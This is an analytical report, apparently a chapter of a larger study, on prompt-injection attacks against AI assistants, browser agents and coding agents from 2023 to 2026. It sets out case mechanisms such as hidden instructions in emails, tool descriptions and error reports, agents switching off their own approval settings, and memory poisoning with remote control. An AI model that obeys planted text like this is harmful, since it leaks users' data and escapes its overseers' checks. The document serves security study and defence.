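Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on a major AI application. Whether it was the first depends on the definition, because Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bing Chat needed no click either, and Zenity's email worked without being opened. Ravia claims more narrowly that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the assistant at the hostile material or the attacker could take only a limited kind of data. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extension of a leak that researchers had already found in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new mainly in combining an outsider's email, an ordinary question and a wide choice of data.

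### What a demonstration can prove

Aim proved that Microsoft 365 Copilot was vulnerable in January 2025. Anyone else who had discovered the method could have used it until Microsoft fixed the flaw. However, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim knew of no affected customers.

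The wording of such reports can mislead. The full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, and they describe it as the first known case in which someone weaponized prompt injection to take data from a working product. Yet their timeline records no use in the wild, and they credit the private report with preventing harm. "Real-world" here means that the product was real. Incident databases can mislead too. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for the Slack AI flaw, *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), although nobody has identified a victim. A count of attacks that included such entries would include researchers' demonstrations.

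A developer's statement that it has found no abuse is useful but not conclusive evidence. Microsoft and Salesforce run these assistants on their own servers and can search records that outsiders never see. But they have an interest in finding no abuse, and the Slack and Copilot attacks could keep the hostile message out of the assistant's list of sources.

Demonstrations also provide little evidence of how often an attack would succeed. Researchers publish the attempts that worked, usually after adjusting them to one product, and many of these researchers work for companies that sell a defence. A demonstration shows that s in the earlier formula was above zero for one product on one date. It does not show how many suitable victims a criminal could reach, what the attack would cost to repeat or how much the stolen data would sell for.

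### The same leak in other products

Within six months of EchoLeak's publication, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, had published similar findings about Salesforce and Google.

The first, ForcedLeak, involved Agentforce, the agents that Salesforce put on general sale in October 2024. Noma showed that an outsider could get customer records from these agents by entering text in the web form that many companies provide for prospective customers. The text stayed in the sales database until an employee asked an agent about the new contact, and the agent then sent the records to the outsider. Noma had also been able to buy an expired address that Salesforce trusted. Noma reported the flaw in July 2025. Salesforce began restricting its agents to a list of trusted addresses in early September, and Noma published its findings later that month.

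In December 2025 Noma disclosed GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's mail, calendars and documents. An outsider could plant instructions in a shared document, an invitation or an email, and an employee's ordinary search would trigger them. Google changed how the product retrieves and handles such material before Noma published. In both cases, as with EchoLeak, the outsider used a channel that a company can't easily close, because strangers use it to send enquiries and invitations.

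Two Copilot flaws found later could again be exploited only if the user clicked a link. Reprompt, which the security company Varonis published in January 2026, affected the consumer version. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, one click on a genuine Microsoft link was enough, and the data theft could continue after the user had closed the chat. CyberMaterial reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and that it had not affected business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis later found SearchLeak in the business version. According to Windows Central, it allowed a malicious link to expose login codes and sensitive email. Needing a click makes such attacks harder, but criminals who send phishing mail already know how to get people to click.

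### Browsers that act in the user's accounts

The workplace assistants could mostly read and reply. An agent in a browser can also visit websites where the user is logged in and click buttons there. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* dates the first well-known product of this kind, Perplexity's browser Comet, to July 2025.

On 20 August Brave, which makes a competing browser, published an attack on Comet. A user asked Comet to summarise a discussion on Reddit, and one of the comments contained instructions. Comet opened the user's Perplexity account, found the email address, read a one-time login code in the user's Gmail and posted both where the attacker could see them and use them to take over the account. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another, but that protection doesn't help when the browser's own agent visits both Reddit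 and Gmail as the user. Brave had reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity's first repair was incomplete, and after publication Brave added that a later one hadn't fully solved the problem either.

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025, and researchers reported the first flaws less than a week later. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, found that Atlas could mistake certain text in its address bar for a command from the user. The user had to paste the text in, so this was less serious than the Comet attack. LayerX, another vendor, reported a way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had expected some kind of attack, so Atlas came with a mode in which the agent works without the user's logged-in accounts, and on some sensitive sites the agent stops unless the user is watching. Both measures limit the damage after an injection succeeds, but they make the agent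 less useful.

In August 2025, Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model operate the browser. The security company Koi reported on 26 December that a website could give the extension instructions as though the user had typed them. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 15 January 2026 by limiting which web addresses the extension would accept instructions from, as VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports.

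In spring 2026 LayerX found a related flaw, which it named ClaudeBleed. It let another browser extension with no special permissions direct Claude to act in the user's Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub accounts. In May Anthropic responded by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks. On 21 May Manifold Security reported that a rogue extension could still start those tasks, three of which concern the user's mail, latest document and calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic had limited the requests without restricting who could make them.

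By default, Claude shows an approval box before it does such a task. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 with the box and 9.6 for users who had turned on the setting "Act without asking". Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which it described as open "pending a complete fix". The Hacker News (2026) independently examined the current version of the extension and found the flaw still there on 14 July, 54 days after Manifold's report.

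Some of the coverage overstated this finding. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, writes that any extension a user installs could hijack Claude, but the extension must be able to run code on Anthropic's website. Malwarebytes lists sending email among the possible results, whereas The Hacker News, which had looked at the code, describes the task as reading mail. A malicious extension with access to many websites is also dangerous without Claude.

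Manifold's classification of the flaw as indirect prompt injection is also doubtful, because the attacker supplies no text and only starts a task that Anthropic wrote. LayerX's description of ClaudeBleed as a confused deputy fits better. Training a model to ignore hostile text would not have helped, since the model received none, and Manifold got the same result with three different Claude models.

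The latest report, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (4 November 2026), describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Anthropic's desktop agent, which can run commands. A rogue browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer or on another computer signed in to the same account, so an extension on someone's home machine could reach an employer's laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, whose company sells protection against such extensions, argues that other Claude features have the same design. The Hacker News also covered the finding in *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026).

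### How long researchers took

The table gives the earliest finding described above for each product. The delays are upper limits, because someone may have found a flaw sooner without reporting it.

| Product | Reached users | First report or demonstration | Delay | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | February 2023 | By 1 March 2023 | 3 weeks | 1 March 2023 |
| ChatGPT plugins | 12 May 2023 | May 2023 | Under 3 weeks | May 2023 |
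| Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | 17 January 2024 | 11 weeks | August 2024 |
| Slack AI | February 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 6 months | August 2024 |
| Agentforce | October 2024 | July 2025 | 9 months | September 2025 |
| Comet | July 2025 | 25 July 2025 | Under 4 weeks | 20 August 2025 |
| Claude for Chrome | August 2025, as a test | 26 December 2025 | 4 months | 2026 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 21 October 2025 | October 2025 | Under a week | October 2025 |

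Researchers published attacks on most of these products within weeks or a few months, as predicted, and on all of them within a year. The two that took longest are business products, which researchers can't simply download and try at home. That may explain the delay, but two cases are too few to be sure.

Researchers were already fast in 2023, so the table shows no clear acceleration. The larger change was in what their attacks could do. In early 2023, a hostile page could corrupt an assistant's answer or extract a name. By the summer of 2025, a Reddit comment could make an assistant open the user's mailbox and help an attacker take over an account. Attacks could do more mostly because developers had given assistants more permissions in the meantime.

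Fixing a flaw often took longer than finding it. Microsoft took 68 days to fix the Bing Chat flaw and about four months to fix EchoLeak. During that time, at least one outsider knew how to exploit each flaw.

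## Researchers' demonstrations against agents that run code and call outside tools

An agent in a browser can act in the accounts where its user is logged in, while an agent with a command line, a text interface for operating a computer, can do almost anything its user can do on that machine. If the user is a programmer, the agent can read unreleased source code, use stored passwords for the company's servers and often publish software that other people's computers install automatically. Coding agents usually have this access from the start because they run under the programmer's own account.

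Remote code execution in older software usually depends on a programming error that lets an outsider's data run as a program. A coding agent is designed to run commands, so if it mistakes a stranger's text for its user's instructions, the stranger can run commands on the machine even though every part of the software worked as intended. OpenAI kept its code interpreter offline in 2023, but later agents had internet access, and many ran on their users' own computers.

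### The first attacks on computer use

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic gave developers access to computer use, a feature in which its model Claude receives screenshots of a desktop and responds with mouse movements, keystrokes and commands. Two days later Rehberger, who had found the image leak in Bing Chat, published a demonstration in which he asked Claude to visit a web page. Text on the page got Claude to download and run a program that gave him remote control of the computer. In the same week HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, reported that a PDF had led Claude to delete the files on a test machine.

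This was not an ordinary bug that Anthropic could patch. Its documentation already warned that Claude might follow instructions in web pages and images, and advised developers to run the feature with few privileges inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one. For a developer who followed that advice, the attack would have compromised only a disposable machine. But once the model obeyed the page, no other safeguard prevented the page's author from running commands.

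### Coding assistants in the summer of 2025

A coding assistant is useful mainly because it works on the programmer's real files, so running it on a disposable machine is less convenient. Developers relied more on approval, where the assistant proposes a command and the programmer accepts or refuses it. In the summer of 2025, researchers found several ways to bypass that step using text written by an outsider.

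GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, could edit a project's files without asking, including the settings file that controlled whether Copilot needed approval to run commands. Rehberger showed that hostile text in a project or on a web page could make Copilot turn off the approval requirement and then run the attacker's commands. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August and listed it as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software flaws that companies use to check whether their software needs an update.

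Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar weakness. Aim Labs, which had found EchoLeak earlier that year, connected Cursor to Slack through MCP and asked it to summarise some messages. A message from an outsider made Cursor add an entry to the file that lists its outside tools, and Cursor then started the program named in the entry. Refusing the change didn't help, because Cursor had already saved it. Aim Labs named the flaw CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135). The security vendor Check Point found that Cursor asked users to approve each entry in that file only once. Someone with access to a shared project could therefore add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it and then change it. Check Point named this flaw MCPoison.

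Google released Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, on 25 June 2025. Two days later the security company Tracebit reported that a user who approved one harmless command might unknowingly authorise others, because Google's check compared new commands with approved ones too loosely. Cyera's *From Prompt to Exploit* describes two more flaws in Gemini CLI, which Google also fixed. One involved prompt injection, and the other was in how the agent installed an extension.

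| Flaw | Reported by | Reported | Fix released | Days | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI command check | Tracebit | 27 June 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 28 | No public score |
| GitHub Copilot settings | Rehberger | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 44 | 7.8 |
| CurXecute in Cursor | Aim Labs | 7 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 22 | 8.6 |
| MCPoison in Cursor | Check Point | 16 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 13 | 7.2 |

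These fixes came faster than Microsoft's repairs to Bing Chat and EchoLeak, but the comparison overstates how quickly the coding tools' users were protected. The EchoLeak repair reached every customer at once, while a program on a programmer's computer stays vulnerable until the programmer updates it. The dates in the table are therefore the earliest on which anyone was safe.

Timing also explains part of the cluster. Security companies save findings for the large conferences in early August, and Rehberger ran a campaign that month, publishing a flaw in an AI product almost every day. Researchers had plainly turned their attention to coding tools, but a burst of publications doesn't mean that the tools had suddenly become less safe.

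The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that Google had fixed a flaw in Gemini CLI with the maximum severity score of 10. According to Novee Security, which described the flaw, an outsider with no privileges could make the program load hostile content as its own configuration. This ran commands before the agent's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain it, had started, and it didn't require the model to misread anything.

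### Hostile descriptions of tools

CurXecute needed a connection to Slack, and MCP made such connections easy. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent tools, each described in plain language. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to call, so whoever writes them can add text to the model's input before the user has asked for anything.

On 1 April 2025, a little over four months after Anthropic published MCP, the Swiss start-up Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could hide instructions to an agent in a tool's description. In its example, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained instructions that the user didn't see. They led Cursor to read the user's private login keys and send them to the server along with the numbers. Cursor asked for approval, but the approval box showed only part of what it was about to send. In another test, a tool description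 from a malicious server changed how the agent used a legitimate email tool from a different server, so that messages went to the attacker regardless of the address the user had given.

Microsoft (2025) warned later that month that a server's operator can also change a description after the user has approved the tool, which some researchers call a "rug pull". Microsoft considered this particularly dangerous when the server runs on somebody else's computer. An MCP server that the user installs locally already runs with the user's permissions, so a malicious one can steal the keys without involving the model. A remote server has no such access, but a hostile description gives its operator a way to reach the user's files through the agent.

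In May, Invariant Labs published an attack that did not need a malicious tool. An outsider put hostile text in an issue, a public bug report or request, on someone's project on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. When the owner asked an agent to look through the open issues, the agent read the owner's private projects and published information from them in the public one. The owner had connected only GitHub's official server. Checking a tool's description would not have caught the attack, because the hostile text was in the data the tool returned.

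### Error reports

Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, applied the same idea to Sentry, a source that few people would think of as public. Sentry collects error reports from companies' apps and websites. To receive reports from visitors' browsers, it gives each customer a key that anyone can find in the site's code. The key lets people send reports but not read them, so Sentry considers it safe to publish.

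Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, published on 9 June 2026, describes how an attacker can hijack a coding agent that uses MCP to read error reports from Sentry, an error-tracking service. An outsider submits a false error report containing a command disguised as Sentry's own advice. When a programmer later asks the agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent runs the command with the programmer's permissions. This can expose the passwords and keys on the machine and the addresses of private code repositories. Tenet called the attack "agentjacking".

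Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a false report. The count doesn't show whether anyone had attacked these organisations or how many of them had connected an agent to Sentry, so N in the earlier formula could be much smaller.

The reported success rate was 85 per cent across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but accounts of the test differ. Tenet describes controlled testing, while Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes more than 100 "real-world targets". The company Pinggy says on its blog that Tenet tested more than 100 organisations with their consent. If so, these were authorised tests rather than use in the wild.

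Pinggy attributes most of the failed attacks to agents that stopped to ask before running an unfamiliar package, though it dismisses this as a coincidence of how users had configured those agents. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop the attack, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June and published six days later, giving it much less time than the months Microsoft had for EchoLeak. Sentry acknowledged the report and blocked one piece of text from Tenet's demonstration, but declined to attempt a deeper fix, which it called "technically not defensible". Pinggy explains that Sentry can't tell a hostile report from a genuine one, because genuine reports also contain code. Sentry has a fair point, since it delivered the report correctly and the agent ran the command. But Sentry also supplied the MCP server that passed strangers'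 reports to agents, and it could at least have labelled them as external.

Agentjacking is harder to prevent than an attack through an ordinary web page. Developers can train an agent to treat commands on web pages with suspicion, because someone who asks for a summary of a page rarely wants the agent to do what the page says. But a programmer who asks for an error to be fixed wants the agent to act on the error report, so training it to ignore advice in such reports would make it worse at the task. The Next Web notes that the same problem affects support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation, which also contain instructions.

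### Code from strangers and colleagues

Programmers also expect an agent to follow a project's setup instructions. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (25 June 2026), Hall and Engelbrecht described an attack through a repository, the online folder that holds a project's code. They work for 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems and sells security services. They asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. None of the project's files contained malicious code, but one of its setup steps fetched a harmful command from elsewhere. Claude Code carried out the step while trying to fix a routine error, and the researchers gained control of the computer.

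Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, though the label fits loosely, because the user asked Claude Code to set up the project and it did. A programmer who followed the same instructions by hand would have lost control of the computer in the same way. The agent contributed by continuing past the error without giving anyone a reason to look more closely. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users everything a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. They record no reply from Anthropic.

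On 21 July, Manifold Security published a clearer case of a confused deputy, an attack that used the description of a pull request in Azure DevOps. Companies use this Microsoft service to store code and manage projects. Programmers propose changes through pull requests, which colleagues review before accepting, sometimes with an agent's help. According to Rankiteo's *Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Enables Silent Data Theft via AI Coding Assistants*, the description contained text that the website hid from people but Microsoft's MCP server passed on to the agent. The agent then opened confidential pages in another project and copied them into a comment where the attacker could read them. It could also approve the attacker's change and start automated jobs in projects unrelated to the review.

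Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, stresses that the agent works with the developer's permissions, which here let the reviewer see a project that the attacker had no right to see. In a private project, the attacker must already be able to propose a change, so the most likely attackers are insiders, contractors and people who have broken into a colleague's account. The same need for prior access limited the Slack AI attack of 2024.

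*Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com, describes a safeguard that Microsoft had built against such text but had not applied to pull request descriptions. This gap resembles those behind EchoLeak. According to Rankiteo, Microsoft acknowledged Manifold's report.

Agents that respond to public projects automatically are more exposed than agents that wait for a reviewer, because anyone can open an issue. By the summer, such attacks had already gone beyond demonstrations. Willison (2026) recounts in *Clinejection* how an issue title was enough to compromise releases of the coding tool Cline.

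### Plugins

A plugin is a package that can add skills, commands and connections to an agent. Red Hat (2026), a business software company, warned in August that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs outside a sandbox with all the user's permissions. A skill may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user agrees to install the plugin but doesn't approve each of these steps individually.

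Pinning is the main protection against a plugin that turns malicious after it has been reviewed. Someone reviews one exact version of the code, the marketplace records that version, and agents are supposed to install only that version. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the approved version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version.

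AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace and filter, describes the result as zero-click remote code execution. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the user need not do anything because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could become malicious overnight. But the attacker first had to control a plugin that people already used, either by writing a popular one or by taking over someone else's. AIR's "millions of agents" are those that ran the faulty software, and any one attacker could have reached far fewer.

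AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, meaning the first to let attackers reach agents through the channels that distribute their software. This claim is hard to reconcile with AIR's earlier finding, mentioned in the same post, that researchers could hijack 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, by taking over the repositories behind them.

The flaw is real, since two of the developers fixed it. According to Trent, AIR built working attacks in May and reported them in June. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 of Codex. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by 21 September and that Google would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

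Constantin describes the repair for Plugin4Shell as a single line of code that compares what arrived with what the agent asked for and stops if they differ. Plugin4Shell was an ordinary programming error, and it worked without a model having to obey hostile text. Sentry had no such option in June, because Agentjacking depends on a model's inability to reliably separate data from instructions, which nobody can correct with one line of code.

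Security vendors produced most of these reports, though the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organisation, also built and filmed a working exploit against Claude Code. The vendors' commercial interest affects their estimates of how many people are in danger more than their claims that a flaw exists, which developers can check and often confirm by fixing the flaw.

Attackers have gained new channels, but they can still use the original one, web pages. On 2 November 2026, *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reported a group of flaws in the browsers inside Cursor, Copilot, Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's editor VS Code. A malicious page could steal passwords and reach files on the computer. It could also persuade an agent to disable its own safeguards, as Rehberger had done with Copilot's settings more than a year before.

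### Who answers for an approval

Developers have not accepted all of these findings as flaws. In a personal blog post, *It's not a bug, it's spec*, Kwon says that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVEs for a weakness in their coding tools that resembled CurXecute. Hostile text in a project could make the agent rewrite the file that lists its outside tools and so run an attacker's code. The companies' reason was that changing the file "requires explicit user permission". Kwon replies that in practice this permission often amounts to having installed the editor.

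The companies' position has some merit. A coding agent that could never change files or run commands would be of little use, and declaring a stranger's project trustworthy was risky long before AI. The 0DIN demonstration supports the companies, since the same instructions would have fooled a person working without an agent. Developers would be answerable for much of the malicious software on the internet if they had to treat every harmful command that a user allowed as a flaw in the agent.

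This defence works only if the user approved what happened, and in several of the cases above the user had not. Users can't reasonably be held responsible for a decision that the software misrepresented or ignored. Cursor acted on a change that the user had refused, the approval box in Invariant's demonstration left out the stolen keys, and Plugin4Shell replaced the code that a reviewer had accepted. In July 2026 the security company Wiz added another example, which it named GhostApproval. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reports that attackers could bypass approval in all six coding assistants by using symbolic links, which are files that point to other files.

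Companies have also differed on which flaws to treat as security vulnerabilities. Microsoft gave the Copilot settings flaw a CVE and a fix in 2025, although it too involved an agent rewriting a file that controlled its own behaviour. ThreatCluster's *AI Vendors Downplay Security Flaws in Popular Tools*, a summary of an article in The Register, describes how researchers stole keys from three agents, made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, that work automatically on GitHub. All three companies paid the researchers a reward, but none assigned a CVE or published an advisory. According to ThreatCluster, Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 for it and updated its documentation. The summary also says that Anthropic would not change a part of MCP's design that researchers believed put 200,000 servers at risk.

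Whether something counts as a flaw can affect whether customers learn about it. Many companies find out which programs need updating by checking their installed software against the CVE catalogue. If a developer changes only its documentation, that check turns up nothing, and customers who don't reread the documentation may keep running an agent in a way the developer now considers unsafe.

Tenet's test suggests that approval can work when the agent asks about the command it will actually run. But the programmer has just asked for a repair, and the command in the approval box looks like one. To refuse it, the programmer has to recognise an unfamiliar package as suspicious, and many people use an agent to avoid that kind of checking.

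## How attacks grew from one step to several, 2023 to 2026

An approval box lets a user check one action at a time. It is less useful against an attack that saves a note in an agent's memory today and exploits it next week, because saving the note looks harmless and the later action seems to follow from what the agent knows about its user. Brodt and colleagues divide attacks into seven stages, the first two of which are prompt injection and jailbreaking. To find out how common longer attacks have become, they took 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which stages each one covered.

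### The seven stages

The model adapts the cyber kill chain, which the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to divide an intrusion into stages. Brodt and colleagues call their version the promptware kill chain, using "promptware" to mean prompts that work like malicious software. The counts below are totals from their list of cases.

| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 | First case |
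|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | 36 | February 2023 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or its developer's instructions forbid | 33 | February 2023 |
| Reconnaissance | The planted text makes the model look for files, tools and accounts worth using | 1 | August 2024 |
| Persistence | The attacker's instructions outlast the exchange in which they arrived | 17 | March 2024 |
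| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 | October 2024 |
| Lateral movement | The attack passes to another agent, user, program or device | 11 | March 2024 |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data or a payment | 36 | February 2023 |

An attack can skip or merge stages, but command and control (directing the agent remotely) requires persistence, because an agent that doesn't retain the attacker's instructions won't check for new ones. Reconnaissance comes later than in an ordinary intrusion, where attackers study the target before breaking in. It is also rare, probably because researchers usually know which product they are attacking and can plan the remaining steps in advance.

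### Three years of cases

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Share with four or more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2.67 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% | 3.75 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% | 3.95 |

By this count, 22 of the 36 cases cover four or more stages. Brodt and colleagues say at least 21 in their abstract and at least 15 in their introduction, but 15 is the number for the last period alone. They also report both five and six cases of persistence in 2024, and their list supports five.

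The average number of stages per attack rose by about one between 2023 and 2024 and by only a fifth of a stage afterwards, although Brodt and colleagues write that coverage has "increased steadily". The first five-stage attack dates from March 2024, and no later case had more stages. The 2023 average is based on just three cases.

The targets changed more clearly after 2024. Seven of the 21 most recent cases, including the Copilot and Cursor flaws of summer 2025, involved coding assistants, compared with none in the earlier periods. Five of those seven covered at least four stages.

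### What access to messages added

Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the kill-chain paper with three others, had earlier helped produce the first five-stage case. In the Morris II study of March 2024, he and two colleagues built a text-only worm, an attack that copies itself from victim to victim. It is named after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

The worm spread through email assistants that consulted stored mail when writing replies. It arrived as hostile text in an email. When the assistant later retrieved that email, the model copied the text into an outgoing message, and the recipient's assistant could then do the same. The worm could also steal data and send spam. It abused the permissions to read old messages and write new ones, which a mail assistant can hardly work without.

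In the earlier formula, a worm raises N, the number of agents the attack reaches, without further work by the attacker, because the victims spread it. But it can spread only where many recipients use assistants with the same weakness, and a user who reads each draft before sending it may notice the odd text. The list has two more cases in the worm category, both demonstrations. One spread between cooperating agents and the other through code repositories.

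Access to other apps on the same device gave attackers another way to spread. In August 2025 Nassi, with Stav Cohen and Or Yair, published *Invitation Is All You Need*, a set of attacks on Google Assistant. The hostile text came in a calendar invitation and entered the conversation only when the user asked about upcoming events. In one demonstration, the assistant, which had permission to open other apps, then started a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. Other attacks operated smart-home devices in the victim's house.

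### What memory added

A hostile email or invitation takes effect only if the assistant retrieves it, whereas ChatGPT can draw on hostile text in its long-term memory in every new conversation. Brodt and colleagues consider storage in memory a stronger kind of persistence.

OpenAI released ChatGPT's memory feature to paying subscribers at the end of April 2024. In September, Rehberger published SpAIware, an attack in which a web page that ChatGPT opened for the user planted instructions in its memory. ChatGPT then kept leaking the user's data in later conversations unrelated to the page. The attack was published about five months after the feature's release, which fits the prediction that researchers would be quick.

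In October 2024 Rehberger went further with an attack he called ZombAI, in which the planted memory made ChatGPT check an outside page for new instructions. He could then change what ChatGPT did without attacking it again, and a criminal using the same method could have decided what to steal after seeing what was there. Brodt and colleagues found only one other case of remote control through prompts, the Reprompt attack on Copilot, which they describe as persisting only within a session.

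In January 2026, the security company Radware published ZombieAgent, an attack that used an email or file to put instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The attack could also send copies of itself in messages.

These cases show that an attacker could poison an agent's memory, but they don't show how often an attempt would work. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) call the earlier demonstrations against deployed systems "anecdotal". In May 2026 they described a more systematic study of an attack they named Trojan Hippo. The attacker uses a single untrusted item, such as an email, to plant instructions in the agent's memory. The instructions stay dormant until the user discusses a sensitive subject like money or health, and the agent then sends personal data to the attacker.

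*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) measured the whole sequence on agents such as OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps its memory in text files and can check the user's mail on a schedule. The tests used a real mail server, with one hostile email among ordinary ones. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply and later acted on it in a new session. Attacks succeeded in 87.5 per cent of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with the model GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6.

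Those rates are high for an attacker who sends one email and gets no feedback. But Zhang and colleagues had trained a model to write the emails, so the rates are for a well-prepared attacker. They are also for users who neither watch what the agent does with its tools nor read its memory. That is probably true of most people, particularly after the memory has grown for weeks, though a user who opened OpenClaw's memory files could find the false entry and delete it.

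An agent can also form a false memory from a true statement. *Is it my preference?* (October 2026) describes a post that truthfully states a preference of one agent's user. Another agent reads the post and stores the preference as its own user's. Models' difficulty in telling who is speaking therefore affects what they store as well as which instructions they follow.

### Memory poisoning by ordinary businesses

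In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were already trying to poison AI assistants' memories to promote themselves. Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including one company that sold security products. The companies had put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking a button opened an assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt contained instructions to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

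These attempts used persistence but did not need remote control or spread. They were also cheap, because ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available. Promoters marketed the tools as a way to improve a site's visibility. This matches the earlier prediction that altered answers would not disappear.

Microsoft's report came about 21 months after ChatGPT's memory reached subscribers. The practice took at most that long to appear, and it could have started well before anyone looked for it. Microsoft's count of prompts doesn't show how many people clicked or how many assistants changed their advice. Microsoft also found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in Copilot no longer worked.

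Microsoft also stressed that every case involved a real business, not a hacker or scammer. That is partly because it was counting promotional prompts. Criminals could have been poisoning memories for other purposes without appearing in the figures.

### What the 36 cases can support

Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of which are researchers' demonstrations. Long attacks are more likely to become prominent because a self-copying email makes a better conference talk than another leaked chat. By 2025, a simple leak through an image was also no longer new. This selection could make attacks look longer each year even if the typical attack had not changed. Eight of the 21 cases in the last period are dated August 2025, the month of the large security conferences.

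A few people also account for much of the list. Rehberger produced 12 of the 36 cases, and Nassi co-wrote three, each with five stages. Without Nassi's cases, the share with four or more stages would still rise, and even more steeply, from 50 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent in the last period.

Rehberger's cases help to show whether attacks grew longer because researchers became more ambitious or because they had more opportunities, since the same person was looking for flaws throughout. His one case from 2023 has three stages, his five from 2024 average 3.8, and his six from 2025 average 4.0. He may have become more ambitious, but ChatGPT had no memory in 2023, so he could not have planted anything in it then. New permissions made the longer attacks possible, and researchers then had good reasons to demonstrate as many stages as they could.

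Some of the growth depends on how Brodt and colleagues coded the cases. They count an email waiting in a mailbox as persistence, but not a hostile web page that stays online and can mislead every visitor's assistant. EchoLeak reaches four stages only because the waiting email counts. If mail, documents and invitations awaiting retrieval were excluded, the number of cases with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17. The share of cases with that many stages would still rise, from 42 per cent in 2024 to 57 per cent in the last period.

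It is less certain when attacks first spread. In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues made a mock assistant forward a hostile email to its whole address book, but the list classifies their study by its attacks on Bing Chat and plugins, and so records no lateral movement. The three 2024 cases with lateral movement all target a general type of system, such as "email assistants", rather than a named commercial product. If those count, the 2023 mock-up arguably should too, which would date the first spread about a year earlier. Lateral movement involving a named product first appears in the list in the summer of 2025.

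The number of stages also doesn't measure how much damage an attack can do. Rehberger's 2024 attack on Claude's computer use gave him remote control of the whole machine, but it counts as only three stages, as does his leak from Bing Chat. Brodt and colleagues count persistence and remote control as stages only when they work through prompts, and once Rehberger could run ordinary malicious software, he no longer needed the model for either.

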